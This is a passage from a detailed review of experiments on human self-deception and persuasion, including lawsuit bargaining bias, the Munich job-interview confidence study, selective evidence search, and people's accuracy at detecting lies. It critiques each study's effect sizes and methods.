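| Gneezy and colleagues | An investment with a commission | Belief that the client would prefer it | 1.52 |
| Schwardmann and van der Weele | Own test result, face to face | Belief about own result | 0.31 |
| Soldà and colleagues | Own test result, in writing | Estimated number of correct answers | 0.11 |

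The two smallest effects are in the last two rows, where people had to persuade others about their own performance. The 0.31 is not far below the replication's 0.39 for the predicted award, but all the other bargaining and advice effects are at least twice as large. One likely reason is that participants who had just taken the test remembered something of how it went, whereas people judging a stranger's accident knew only what the researchers gave them to read.

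Part of the contrast comes from how the studies make their comparisons. In the bargaining studies, the gap between the two sides combines two shifts in opposite directions. If both sides moved equally in the 1993 experiment, each moved by half of the $17,710 gap between their views of a fair settlement. The studies of test performance measure only one shift, because they compare people who expect to persuade someone, or have already tried to, with people who know of no such task.

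The largest effects in the table are also partly a result of how they were standardised. In Chen and Gesche's experiment, the bonus raised the share of advisers who chose the risky lottery for themselves by 17.3 percentage points. This equals a standardised effect of 1.15 only if the standard deviation is 0.15. A yes-or-no choice has a standard deviation that small only if about 2% of people choose one of the two answers. But at least 17% of the advisers offered the bonus must have chosen the risky lottery, so the 0.15 probably describes the comparison group alone. If the groups were of equal size, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole sample would give an effect of about 0.6 at most. By the same reasoning, Gneezy and colleagues' effect of 1.52 would be about 0.9 at most.

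Estimates for the 1993 lawsuit experiment also differ. Stark and Milyavsky calculated effects of 0.53 and 0.42 from its published averages and standard errors, about half the values in the table. The seven original effects for bargaining and advice average 1.06. That average falls to about 0.6 with Stark and Milyavsky's figures for 1993, the replication in place of the 1995 experiment, and the lower values for the advisers. This is still roughly three times the 0.21 average of the two performance studies.

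Even 0.6 may be too high. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that journals have favoured striking results and that researchers designed and piloted their experiments to leave plenty of room for self-persuasion.

### Whether training or warnings prevent it

Law schools teach that a lawyer can argue for a client and still judge the case neutrally. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested this with 391 students in a corporate law course at two leading American law schools. The students worked in groups of three on a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading. One represented the government, one represented the accused trader, and one played a justice. Afterwards, they predicted in an anonymous survey which side would win.

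Half of the students who represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40% of the justices and 20% of the students who argued against it. In most semesters, the students had received their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier. The gap between the two sides was almost the same in the one semester when they got them five days in advance (29 percentage points, compared with 30 overall), so advocates seem to take on most of the bias very early.

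In two of the semesters, half of the students first read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The gap was 26 percentage points among students who read the reminder and 31 among those who received their roles in class but did not read it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the margin of error for the reminded group was plus or minus 26 points, so the experiment can't rule out that reminders help somewhat.

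Spamann points out that a gap of 30 points could arise even if 70% of the students were not affected at all. Stark and Milyavsky also found large differences between people. They measured their students' need for closure, which is a preference for definite answers over ambiguity. They then compared how the two sides valued the case, using the average of the predicted award and the fair settlement. In their model, the two sides' valuations differed by about $15,000 among students one standard deviation above the average need for closure, and by about $3,000 among those one standard deviation below it.

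In ten experiments published in 2020, with 3,104 participants, merely offering people a reward for advocacy changed their beliefs about someone's character, guilt and deserved punishment. The effect also appeared among professional lawyers, and when participants could earn money by forming accurate beliefs. This fits Trivers's account better than Mercier and Sperber's, in which the reward should do little until people start building a case. But the offer may be enough to make people start thinking of arguments.

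Larger payments for accuracy have not helped much. In *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014), students sketched the pleadings in a criminal case as interns for the prosecution or the defence. An offer of €100 for accurately predicting the ruling did not reduce their bias. The bias also persisted after the students gave up their roles and had no more reason to deceive anyone, which counts against the theory that advocates persuade themselves in order to deceive others. Engel and Glockner also describe an experiment by Dan Simon and colleagues, in which people investigated a cheating case on behalf of either a university or the accused student. The investigators leaned toward their own side even though the researchers had told them to be fair and objective.

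Telling people about the bias doesn't work either, according to Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*. Participants who were warned expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were not. Asking people to write down the weaknesses of their own case worked better. The researchers used the motorcycle lawsuit again, with 98 business students, and gave this task to half of the pairs. The gap between the two sides' predictions of the award fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

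These students evidently could judge the case more evenly once they had looked at both sides, so their bias seems to have come largely from neglecting the other side's arguments, as Mercier and Sperber would expect. If they had needed to believe in their case to argue it well, a short writing task should not have removed so much of the bias.

When Stark and Milyavsky had law students list the weaknesses of their client's case, the two sides' predictions no longer differed, but their views of a fair amount were still $15,684 apart. Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues tried a similar exercise with practising lawyers working on real cases, and it did not reduce the lawyers' overconfidence. The researchers suggested that people with more invested in a case's outcome may be harder to talk out of their bias.

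## The Munich experiment on overconfidence and persuasion

The lawsuit and commission experiments measured how arguing for a side changed the advocate, but not whether the change made the advocate more convincing. Schwardmann and van der Weele measured both in Munich. They later recounted that each had been planning a separate experiment in response to von Hippel and Trivers's call for evidence when a mutual friend suggested they join forces.

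The Munich experiment first tested whether the prospect of an interview raises private confidence, and then whether private confidence raises an interviewer's opinion of the applicant. The confidence in the second test came mainly from random feedback rather than self-persuasion, so combining the two results takes some care.

### Confidence before the interview

The 288 participants came in sessions of 16, with eight applicants and eight interviewers in each. Everyone first took the same ten-minute test of 15 puzzles, in which they had to find the missing piece of a pattern. A computer ranked people within anonymous groups of four, but participants did not learn the results until the end. The applicants then learned about the interviews and the €15 they could earn. Next, everyone privately reported how likely they were to be in the top two of their group. The interviewers served as the comparison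 group because they did not yet know about the interviews.

Exactly half of the participants were in the top two, so accurate reports would average 50%. The interviewers averaged 57.8% and the applicants 62.0%. Both groups were overconfident, and the prospect of an interview accounts for about a third of the applicants' excess over 50%.

The gap of 4.2 percentage points is only just significant (p = 0.049), meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twenty. Leaving out a single applicant who had reported 100% would reduce the gap to 3.9 points and raise the p-value to about 0.06, so the result would no longer be significant. Adjusting for test scores strengthens the evidence somewhat, because it removes differences in confidence that come from real differences in performance. The gap is then 4.1 points, with a p-value of about 0.03.

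A follow-up experiment with 400 new participants in October 2016 gave a clearer result. This time, the researchers told half of the applicants about the interviews before they reported their confidence and the other half afterwards. The 100 applicants who already knew reported average confidence of 60.8%, compared with 54.4% for the 300 other participants (p = 0.006). Adjusting for test scores reduces the gap from 6.4 to 4.8 points. Averaging the raw gaps from the two experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about 5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 8. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the prospect of an interview raised reported confidence, at least in this laboratory.

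The standardised effect was about 0.23 in the first experiment and 0.31 in the follow-up. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele later listed 0.31 for the Munich research, which matches only the follow-up.

The reports may not measure belief perfectly, even though accuracy was paid. Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli found in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* that people like betting on their own success, apart from the money they expect to win. This preference would make both groups look more confident than they were. It would explain the gap between them only if knowing about the interview made betting on oneself more appealing.

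### Why confidence rose

To see whether confidence rose because people thought it would help them persuade, Schwardmann and van der Weele asked participants in the follow-up to guess how well some applicants from the first experiment had done in their interviews. Two of these applicants had both placed in the top two and had both told the interviewer 75%, but one had privately reported 75% and the other 35%. Participants who gave the first applicant better odds evidently thought that private confidence helps even when applicants tell the interviewer the same thing.

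Knowing about the interview raised confidence by only half a point among participants who saw no advantage in private confidence. The rise was 1.6 points larger for every ten points of advantage a participant saw, so someone who rated the sincere applicant's chances 40 points higher would have become about seven points more confident.

Schwardmann and van der Weele go too far in calling this pattern "direct evidence" that people deceive themselves in order to persuade. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06), and the interviews may have influenced the guesses, which the researchers collected afterward.

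People may also be wrong about what persuades. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Truth Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive*, had people record true and false video messages about news events. The speakers wrongly expected the true messages to be more believable. If people are similarly wrong about confidence, they could talk themselves into it without becoming more persuasive.

The researchers also tested several other explanations:

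- **Wishful thinking.** Applicants who think interviewers can spot real ability have a reason to hope that they did well, whether or not confidence is persuasive. Participants who held this view more strongly reacted slightly more to the prospect of an interview, but the difference could easily be due to chance.
- **Guilt.** People who dislike lying have more reason to believe what they are about to say. The researchers measured this dislike by asking applicants to imagine themselves as a chief executive who could earn money by misleading shareholders. It had no visible effect on how much confidence rose.
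- **Looking consistent to the researchers.** After the interviews, 24% of applicants reported a private confidence equal to the last number they had told an interviewer. The prospect of an interview did not affect these people significantly more than the others.

These tests were not precise enough to rule out the explanations. The margin of error was about 19 percentage points either way in the test for guilt and about 14 in the test for consistency. The estimate for wishful thinking was almost half as large as the estimate for the belief that confidence is rewarded, and that difference could also be due to chance.

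Assertive participants were more confident whether or not they expected an interview, and being told about one seemed to affect their confidence less. The estimated effect was 12.5 points for the least assertive participants and close to zero for the most assertive. Schwardmann and van der Weele had expected the opposite, reasoning that dominant people care more about impressing others.

In *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, a plan for an experiment in a different setting, Zhang and Rand (2024) called the self-deception explanation popular but untested. They proposed to compare people paid to write persuasive messages about a social issue with people paid only to summarise one side's arguments. If summarising shifts beliefs just as much, the wish to persuade is not needed to explain the shift. Zhang and Rand (2025) stated their position in the title of their next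 paper, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*. Their objection applies less directly to the Munich experiment, where applicants had no arguments to write or summarise.

### How the coloured balls worked

After everyone had reported their confidence, the computer showed each person a ball from one of two virtual urns. The urn held 15 black balls and 5 red ones if the person was in the top two, and 5 black and 15 red otherwise. Participants knew these numbers, so they knew a black ball was good news.

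Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, determines how much the ball should change an applicant's confidence. If 100 applicants each think they have a 60% chance of being in the top two, and 60 of them are, then 45 of those 60 see a black ball and 15 see a red one. Of the other 40, 10 see a black ball and 30 see a red one. Of the 55 applicants who see a black ball, 45 are in the top two, so a black ball should raise an applicant's confidence to 45/55, or 82%. Of the 45 who see a red ball, 15 are in the top two, so a red ball should lower it to 15/45, or 33%.

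People who saw a black ball were more likely to be in the top two, so the researchers compared people only with others who had the same true result. By chance, about a quarter of the applicants in the top two saw a red ball, and about a quarter of the others saw a black one.

Applicants reacted to the ball less than Bayes' rule requires, but they did react. Among applicants with the same true result, those who saw a black ball ended up 17.6 percentage points more confident than those who saw a red one. (This figure and the main results below come from the 12 sessions in which interviewers had no training in spotting lies.)

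The method assumes that the ball affected interviewers only through the applicant's confidence. This is mostly convincing, but good news also puts people in a good mood. If interviewers gave better ratings to applicants who smiled more, some of the measured effect of confidence would actually be an effect of cheerfulness.

### How interviewers responded

The interviews worked like speed dating. When a bell rang, the applicant said the one permitted sentence, which gave their chance of being in the top two as a percentage. The interviewer then had a few seconds to study the applicant's face and body language before the bell rang again. After meeting all four applicants in a group, the interviewer rated the probability that each was in the top two. The four ratings had to add up to 200%, and interviewers could win €10 for accuracy.

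Among applicants with the same true result, those who saw a black ball received ratings 5.65 points higher. Since a black ball also made them 17.6 points more confident, each extra point of private confidence raised the rating by 5.65/17.6, or 0.32 points. The 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.57, so confidence probably helps, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

A simple comparison of more and less confident applicants, which ignores the balls, gives a lower figure of 0.22. One possible reason is that arrogant people are more confident but interviewers dislike them, which would make the simple comparison understate how much confidence itself helps. The difference between 0.22 and 0.32 could also be due to chance.

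The estimate has already fallen once. In a draft from May 2016, Schwardmann and van der Weele had only six sessions with untrained interviewers, and each point of confidence seemed to raise ratings by 0.60 points. After they added six more sessions, the estimate for all 12 was 0.32, so the effect in the new sessions must have been considerably smaller than in the first six.

### Comparing a believer with a bluffer

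Some of this benefit could come from naming a higher number, which a liar can also do. Applicants who were more confident by luck named numbers only 0.26 points higher for each extra point of private confidence. Interviewers' ratings were about 0.28 points higher for each extra point an applicant claimed, and interviewers did not seem to penalise even claims above 90%.

The researchers then estimated the effect of private confidence with the spoken number held fixed, which is the closest the experiment comes to comparing sincere applicants with bluffers. They estimated that each additional point of confidence raised an applicant's rating by 0.29 points, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.55. Suppose two applicants both say 80%, but one privately thinks the chance is 80% and the other thinks it is 50%. The estimate implies that the sincere applicant's rating will be about 9 points higher.

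Schwardmann and van der Weele conclude that what applicants said and how they said it were about equally important, but their own estimates suggest that manner mattered more. Each additional point of private confidence raised the spoken number by only 0.26 points, which added about 0.07 points to the applicant's rating (0.26 × 0.28). Everything other than the number added 0.29 points. If these figures are right, about four-fifths of the benefit came from something other than the words.

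But they may not be right, because applicants chose their own numbers. If two applicants both say 80%, one after seeing a black ball and the other after seeing a red one, the one who saw red had to be bolder, and boldness may itself affect ratings. The comparison understates the value of belief if interviewers find bold people charming and overstates it if they find them pushy, and the experiment cannot show which is the case.

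The researchers tried to raise the numbers spoken by a randomly chosen half of the applicants. According to the 2016 draft, they told this half that higher numbers had led to better payments on average, but these applicants did not name higher numbers than the rest.

The bluffers in Munich also had no training and little time to practise, and many were only exaggerating a belief they partly held. A skilled liar might do as well as a believer, but the experiment provides no evidence either way.

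### How much self-persuasion is worth

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) do not multiply the effects from the two stages, but doing so gives a rough estimate of how much self-persuasion raises ratings. If the prospect of an interview raises private confidence by 4.2 points, and each point raises the rating by 0.32, self-persuasion adds about 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. With the 6.4-point gap from the follow-up, the estimate is about 2 points. Given the uncertainty in both stages, the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about three points. By comparison, interviewers rated women about 7 points lower than otherwise similar men.

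In their 2016 draft, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave a more impressive figure, calculating that four extra points of confidence raised an applicant's chance of winning the €15 by about ten percentage points, worth €1.50. They based this on the first six sessions, when the effect of confidence looked almost twice as large. They may also have misread the result when they assumed that each point of confidence raises the chance of success by 2.7 percentage points. The 0.027 behind this figure is reported with a constant term, which suggests that it is a raw coefficient from a probit model (a standard method for analysing yes-or-no outcomes). If so, each point raises the chance by at most 1.1 percentage points, and four extra points would be worth no more than about 65 cents.

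Multiplying the two effects also assumes that confidence from self-persuasion persuades others as well as confidence from a black ball, which may not be true. Someone who has seen a black ball has a good reason to be confident, but someone who has talked themselves into confidence may still have doubts that show under scrutiny.

Another assumption is that the extra confidence lasts until the interview. In the first experiment, after everyone had seen a ball, the gap between applicants and interviewers was 3.6 points and no longer significant (p = 0.21), partly because the balls had spread people's answers widely.

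The follow-up could have avoided both assumptions, because some applicants learned about the interviews before they reported their confidence and others only afterwards. If early notice made people more confident, and confidence made them more convincing, the first group should have received better ratings, but it did not. When the researchers measured confidence again after the interviews, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared.

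Schwardmann and van der Weele think the second group became more confident as soon as they heard about the interviews. That would fit Trivers's theory and would mean that self-persuasion happens very quickly. But these applicants had also just told four people that they had probably done well, and saying so may have convinced them, just as the students in Festinger and Carlsmith's boring-task experiment seem to have come to believe what they said.

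The comparison was also too small to be decisive. Its margin of error was probably about three rating points either way, judging by the precision of the first experiment, and the expected advantage was only about two. The result therefore doesn't confirm that self-persuasion makes people more persuasive, but it also gives little reason to think that it doesn't.

Any increase in one applicant's rating also lowers the rivals' combined rating, because an interviewer's four ratings always add up to 200. In the first experiment, a black ball raised an applicant's rating by about 5.6 points and lowered the three rivals' ratings by about 1.9 points each. If the prospect of an interview makes all four applicants equally overconfident, nobody gains. The estimate of 1.3 to 2 points applies to an applicant who becomes more confident while the rivals do not.

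### Interviewers trained to spot lies

If belief helps because it removes the signs of lying, it should help most when the audience knows what to look for. Schwardmann and van der Weele tried to test this, the sharpest prediction of Trivers's theory. In six of the sessions, the interviewers first took a three-minute tutorial, based on tips from wikiHow, that told them to watch for fidgeting, face-touching, fast breathing and facial expressions that did not match the words. The applicants in these sessions did not know about the tutorial.

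Private confidence did not help applicants here. With the spoken number held fixed, each extra point of confidence went with a rating 0.25 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The interviewers seemed to have become better at recognising who had really done well, although the tutorial had not covered how to spot ability. They rated applicants in the top two almost 14 points higher than others who had the same private confidence and named the same number.

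This result is unreliable because, by chance, only seven of the 48 applicants in these sessions saw the misleading colour, when about 12 would be expected. Two of the seven were outside the top two and saw a black ball, and they were unusually confident, at 80% on average. The other five were in the top two and saw a red ball, and their confidence averaged only 40%. The estimate depends heavily on how interviewers happened to react to these seven people, and Schwardmann and van der Weele do not rely on it much.

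The 2016 draft also reports six sessions in which the researchers warned applicants about the tutorial before they reported their confidence. On Trivers's theory, a warning should increase self-deception, since the risk of detection is higher. The warned applicants were only 1.8 points more confident than the others, well within the margin of error. However, the numbers they named were almost 5 points higher and no longer depended on what they privately believed. Schwardmann and van der Weele suggest that the warning made the interview seem like a game in which lying was acceptable.

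The estimates below do not hold the spoken number fixed:

| Sessions | Change in rating for each extra point of private confidence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained interviewers, first six sessions | 0.60 | 0.11 to 1.09 |
| Untrained interviewers, all 12 sessions | 0.32 | 0.07 to 0.57 |
| Trained interviewers, applicants not warned | −0.07 | −0.48 to 0.35 |
| Trained interviewers, applicants warned | −0.25 | −0.56 to 0.06 |

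The 2017 paper mentions the warned sessions only in a footnote and does not report their results. These sessions are not a clean test of the theory, because the warning changed how applicants behaved as well as what interviewers noticed. Still, neither set of sessions with trained interviewers shows any sign that belief becomes more valuable when the audience is alert, and both estimates point in the opposite direction.

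### Replication by other researchers

No outside team appears to have repeated the Munich interviews or reanalysed the data. Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, examined the later research on debating tournaments instead. The closest independent experiment, by Soldà and colleagues, found results in the same direction. But their participants made their case in writing, so the audience could not see nervousness in their faces or hear hesitation in their voices.

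## Experiments in which persuaders select their own evidence

Most advocates have more control over their evidence than the applicants in Munich, who had only their memory of the test to go on. A salesperson decides which product reviews to read, and a campaigner decides when to stop looking for problems with a policy. Two teams that included von Hippel let people make such choices and recorded them, to find out how people talk themselves into a claim and whether doing so helps them convince others.

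### How a biased search changes a belief

People can form an inflated belief from entirely genuine evidence. Suppose someone who hopes to think well of a stranger watches up to three videos, each equally likely to show good or bad behaviour, and stops as soon as the good ones outnumber the bad. Half the time, the first video is good and they stop. If it is bad, they keep watching, and one time in four the next two are both good. They end up with mostly good videos five times in eight, compared with four in eight for someone who always watches all three. The share of good videos each such viewer sees is, on average, two-thirds.

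Persuaders can stop searching early without being misled. One good video is weak evidence, and someone who followed Bayes' rule would treat it that way. Such a person could not expect their own search to raise their confidence on average, however they chose what to look at. A selective search therefore inflates beliefs mainly when people treat what they found as a fair sample.

Many people search selectively even when nobody pays them to persuade. A meta-analysis by William Hart and colleagues, cited in *Refugees in the media*, found that people moderately prefer information that agrees with their existing attitudes. People may also give more weight to information they picked themselves. In *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025), an experiment on COVID-19 vaccine information, participants changed their beliefs more in response to information they had selected, even after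 the researchers adjusted for how far it differed from their earlier beliefs. A wish to justify their own past vaccinations did not fully explain this. The participants had nobody to persuade, so the experiment did not test whether a persuasion motive strengthens the effect.

### The videos of Mark

In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) tested whether people search for information differently when they are paid to persuade. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* called this the first published research to support Trivers's idea. According to the article, the researchers asked 306 people online to write a persuasive speech about a fictional man named Mark, with a bonus that depended on how effective it was. They told some participants to present Mark as likable, others to present him as unlikable, and the rest to convey whatever impression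 they formed.

Participants first watched a series of short videos about Mark and could stop at any break. For some, the early videos mostly showed him behaving well, such as returning a wallet, and the later ones showed him catcalling or punching a friend. Others saw the bad behaviour first.

The researchers used the stopping point to measure bias. People paid to make Mark likable stopped watching sooner when the flattering videos came first, and people paid to make him unlikable did the reverse. Boredom would not produce this pattern, because bored viewers should stop early whichever videos come first. Among people paid to make Mark likable, those who saw the flattering videos first also formed a higher opinion of him, and other participants rated their speeches as more convincing.

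The experiment is good evidence that a persuasion motive affects how people search, but weaker evidence that they were deceiving themselves. Someone who has to praise Mark and has just seen three good deeds already has enough material for a speech, and an online worker has good reason to finish quickly, so a person who was knowingly lying would stop at the same point. Viewers who expected the remaining videos to be much like the first few could also think well of him without deceiving themselves.

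According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Self-Deception*, a self-deceiver seems, at a minimum, to hold a false belief "despite evidence to the contrary". Viewers who stopped before the catcalling saw no such evidence, so they count as self-deceived only in the broader sense that von Hippel and Trivers defended.

The evidence linking belief to persuasiveness is weaker. Smith and colleagues assigned the goal and the order of the videos, but not beliefs about Mark. People who had mostly watched him do good deeds thought better of him and had better anecdotes. Their speeches might have been just as convincing if they had privately suspected that Mark was unpleasant. To separate the effects of belief and anecdotes, an experimenter would have to change what people believe about Mark without changing what they can say about him.

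### Choosing which answers to check

*Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2019) studied people's views of themselves. In an online experiment, 600 Americans took a general-knowledge test of 30 questions plus one easy attention-check question. They then did two tasks, each worth up to $2. One was to estimate their score and rank, with rewards for the most accurate estimates. The other was to write a short essay convincing readers that they had done well. Half wrote the essay first and half made the estimates first, and nobody learned about the second task until they had finished the first.

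The researchers also varied what participants could find out about their results. One third received no feedback. Another third saw whether their answers were correct on ten questions that the researchers had picked to match the difficulty of the whole test. The last third chose which ten answers to check. Five people read each essay, guessed the writer's score and rated how convincing the essay was.

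The team then repeated the self-chosen condition in a Brisbane laboratory with 100 students, and another 100 read the essays. These readers could earn up to $10 for an accurate guess, whereas the online readers had received a flat 25 cents and had little reason to read critically.

The table shows the differences reported in the March 2019 working paper between people who wrote the essay first and people who made the estimates first. A positive number means the essay-first group was higher.

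| Condition | Estimated score minus true score | Share of checked answers that were correct | Readers' guess of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, no feedback | 0.61 | – | 0.13 |
| Online, researchers chose the questions | 0.67 | 2.1 percentage points | 0.53 |
| Online, participants chose the questions | 1.18 | 12.3 percentage points | 0.98 |
| Laboratory, participants chose the questions | 2.82 | 12.8 percentage points | 1.05 |

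Across the three online conditions, the difference in the first column averages 0.82 questions (95% interval roughly 0.1 to 1.5), a standardised effect of 0.19. Schwardmann and colleagues listed a smaller figure, 0.11, for the estimates alone, which vary more because true scores vary. In the laboratory, the standardised effect was about 0.8, but this figure is very uncertain because each group had only 50 people.

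Soldà and colleagues describe the difference as overconfidence, but online both groups underestimated their scores. The essay-first group was more accurate, guessing 0.60 questions too low on average, compared with 1.42 in the estimate-first group. Overconfidence better describes the groups' estimates of rank. Both overestimated the share of people they had beaten, the estimate-first group by 19 percentage points and the essay-first group by 23. The essay-first group overestimated its scores only in the laboratory, by 1.26 questions.

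### Who searched selectively

Online, the 12-point difference in feedback came from the people who made their estimates first. They checked answers that were correct 12 percentage points less often than their answers on the whole test, while the essay-first group's choices were almost perfectly representative. The online difference is therefore not clear evidence that persuaders seek good news.

Picking hard questions makes sense for someone who wants to be accurate, because checking a guess tells you more than checking an answer you are sure of, such as that Titan is a moon of Saturn. The online persuaders did not favor hard questions, but they did not seek flattering results either. The laboratory persuaders did seek flattering results. The answers they checked were correct 12 points more often than their answers overall, while the answers the estimate-first group checked were correct about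 5 points less often than that group's answers overall.

Choosing easy questions also does not prove self-deception. In the laboratory, the essay-first group was told that the feedback would help them write the essay, and a person who was knowingly lying would also want a good result to quote. One online participant who called the test "a snap" reported checking mostly the answers they were less sure about and getting nine out of ten right. This person's true score was 21 out of 31.

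However, the paid estimates people made afterwards were higher, which suggests that they weren't only collecting material but partly believed the picture they had put together for their readers. But they made these estimates after writing the essay, so writing it may have convinced them. The choice of questions is the only evidence here from before they tried to persuade anyone.

Soldà and colleagues preregistered the prediction that the persuasion task would affect confidence more when people had more freedom to choose their feedback. They did not find clear evidence for this. The online effect was 0.57 questions larger with self-chosen feedback than with none, with a margin of error of about 1.7 questions either way. The experiment was too small to confirm the prediction or to rule out a substantial effect.

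In an article for general readers, Soldà goes further, writing that how much people deceive themselves depends on their "mental wiggle room", meaning their freedom to avoid or reinterpret bad news. The experiment supports this claim when applied to which questions people checked, but not to how confident they became.

The researchers also estimated that each extra percentage point of correct answers in the feedback raised people's beliefs by about 0.13 questions. They assumed that writing the essay first changed beliefs only through the feedback people chose. They therefore attributed the entire rise in confidence to the search for feedback, including any part that came from writing the essay or wanting to do well at persuasion. The assumption is probably too strong, because the Munich applicants became more confident without any feedback to choose.

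### Whether confidence made the essays more persuasive

Online readers guessed, on average, that the essay-first group had answered 22.36 questions correctly and the estimate-first group 21.82. The difference of 0.55 questions (before rounding) is significant in a test that compares ranks (p = 0.005). But the reported standard error of the difference in averages implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 1.3, which includes zero. Readers found the two groups' essays about equally convincing, with average ratings of 3.16 and 3.13. In the laboratory, readers rated the essay-first group's essays slightly less convincing but guessed higher scores for that group, and neither difference was significant.

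An essay can raise readers' guesses without seeming more convincing. A reader may find "I got nine out of ten" no more persuasive as writing than a story about winning pub quizzes, but still guess a higher score after reading it.

Soldà and colleagues estimated the effect of confidence itself using only the people in both studies who had chosen their own feedback, with task order as the instrument. The essay-first group estimated their scores 1.43 questions higher than the estimate-first group did, and readers guessed their scores 1.00 higher. If the order affected readers only by changing the writers' confidence, each extra question of confidence raised the readers' guess by 1.00/1.43, or 0.70 questions. Adjusting for true scores reduces this to 0.63, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 1.01.

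The order of the tasks was random, so it is fair to conclude that it affected the readers' guesses, if the difference is not due to chance. Attributing the effect to confidence is much harder to justify, because writing the essay first could have changed it in other ways:

- **Better material.** The essay-first group had chosen questions on which they did better, and could quote the results.
- **More effort.** They wrote when they were fresher, before spending time on the estimates.
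- **No earlier commitment.** The other group had just put down an honest estimate, and some may have felt bound to repeat it or uncomfortable about exceeding it.

All of these would make the effect of confidence look larger than it is. The Munich experiment avoided the problem of better material because its applicants could not mention the coloured ball.

Soldà and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is restrictive, and they had other online workers record what each essay mentioned. Among online participants who chose their own questions, 46% of the essay-first group mentioned their feedback, compared with 26% of the estimate-first group. In the laboratory, the essay-first group mentioned it less often (36% compared with 42%), yet the estimated effect of confidence was still positive and significant. The researchers conclude that mentioning feedback does not explain their result.

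This is only partly reassuring, because the workers recorded whether an essay mentioned feedback, not how good the feedback was. In the laboratory, the essay-first group had been right on 75% of the questions they checked and the others on 62%, so even if both groups mentioned their results equally often, the essay-first group would have had better results to report. When nobody had feedback to quote, the readers' guesses differed by only 0.13 questions, which also fits this explanation, although that estimate is very imprecise.

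Another weakness is that the order of the tasks, which serves as the instrument, had only a modest effect on confidence online. Economists measure an instrument's strength with an F-statistic, which by a common rule of thumb should be at least 10. The working paper reports 107.64 for the online study, but that figure is for a whole regression that includes participants' true scores, which predict their estimates well. The F-statistic for the order alone is about 5.4 online, about 15 in the laboratory and about 17 for the two studies together. The online estimate is therefore unreliable even if the order worked only through confidence, and the pooled estimate depends a good deal on the 100 students in Brisbane.

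### A cleaner source of random confidence

The participants who saw ten questions chosen by the researchers provide a somewhat better test. They all saw the same ten, which happened to be easier for some than for others with the same total score. Soldà and colleagues used this luck as an instrument for confidence and estimated that each one-question increase in confidence raised the readers' guess by 0.31 questions, with a 95% interval from just below zero to about 0.64.

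The estimate of 0.31 is half the size of the main estimate and very close to the Munich figure of 0.32 rating points for each point of confidence. The match may be a coincidence, because both estimates are imprecise and the tasks were very different. Lucky participants could also quote their results here, and of those who wrote their essay first, 47% mentioned the feedback, so even 0.31 may overstate the effect of confidence alone.

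Soldà and colleagues presented the effect on persuasiveness as one of their main findings in their March 2019 working paper. In the abstract of the journal version, they call the evidence for it only "suggestive", which is a fairer description.

The same team later used random feedback from the start in *Absolute Versus Relative Success* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2021). In this experiment, 298 university students bargained in pairs after receiving a noisy signal that made some of them more confident by chance. The more confident negotiators did better than their partners but earned less money overall. Bargaining differs from persuasion because a stubborn negotiator can win a larger share without convincing anyone.

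### Forgetting in front of an important audience

People can also select evidence from their own memory. *How Do Incentives Lead to Deception in Advisor–Client Interactions* describes a study by Rasyid Sanitioso and colleagues in which some people were led to think that introverts do better academically and others were led to think the opposite. The first group recalled more examples of their own introverted behaviour, and recalled them faster, than the second.

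Hui Jing Lu and Lei Chang (2014) looked for an effect closer to the one in Trivers's theory, in which people lose access to a fact while they need to hide it and recover it later. They had participants recall the same material twice, once while deceiving someone and again afterwards. Participants remembered less the first time if the person they were deceiving had higher status, which Lu and Chang attributed to the worse consequences of being caught. Because the design tests the same person's memory twice, it comes nearer than the search experiments to meeting Pinker's requirement that the mind keep an accurate version of the facts. But a high-status audience may also make people nervous, and nervous people forget things they aren't trying to hide.

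In *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load*, Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2019) followed up with three experiments on status, memory and mental effort. They conclude that self-deception works through an involuntary failure of conscious memory, and that deception becomes more likely when the deceiver's mind is busier. In Valdesolo and DeSteno's experiment, by contrast, people stopped making self-serving judgements when they had to remember digits. The results may differ because people need to think of a justification to excuse an unfair choice, but not to forget an awkward fact.

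## Whether audiences can tell sincere from insincere advocates

Believing a claim protects an advocate from detection only if the audience would have noticed a lie. Vrij argued that audiences seldom do, and many experiments supported him. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

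The judges believed 61% of the true statements and about 52% of the lies, so honest speakers had an advantage of about nine percentage points. In the used-car example, nine points are worth about €90, slightly less than the €100 cost of the false belief, so the seller would do better to lie.

This result is fairly stable. After allowing for chance, Bond and DePaulo estimated that accuracy differs between studies with a standard deviation of only 4.5 percentage points. Individual judges also barely differ in their ability to detect lies, according to Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*

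People seem to learn very little about a speaker's sincerity from the speaker's face. Judges who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 53% for those who only listened and 54% for those who did both. In experiments that compared formats directly, people who read a transcript did about as well as people who watched and listened. In the Munich interviews, by contrast, confident applicants seemed to gain more from their manner than from the number they named. But those interviewers were judging how well applicants had done on a test, and someone can look capable without looking honest.

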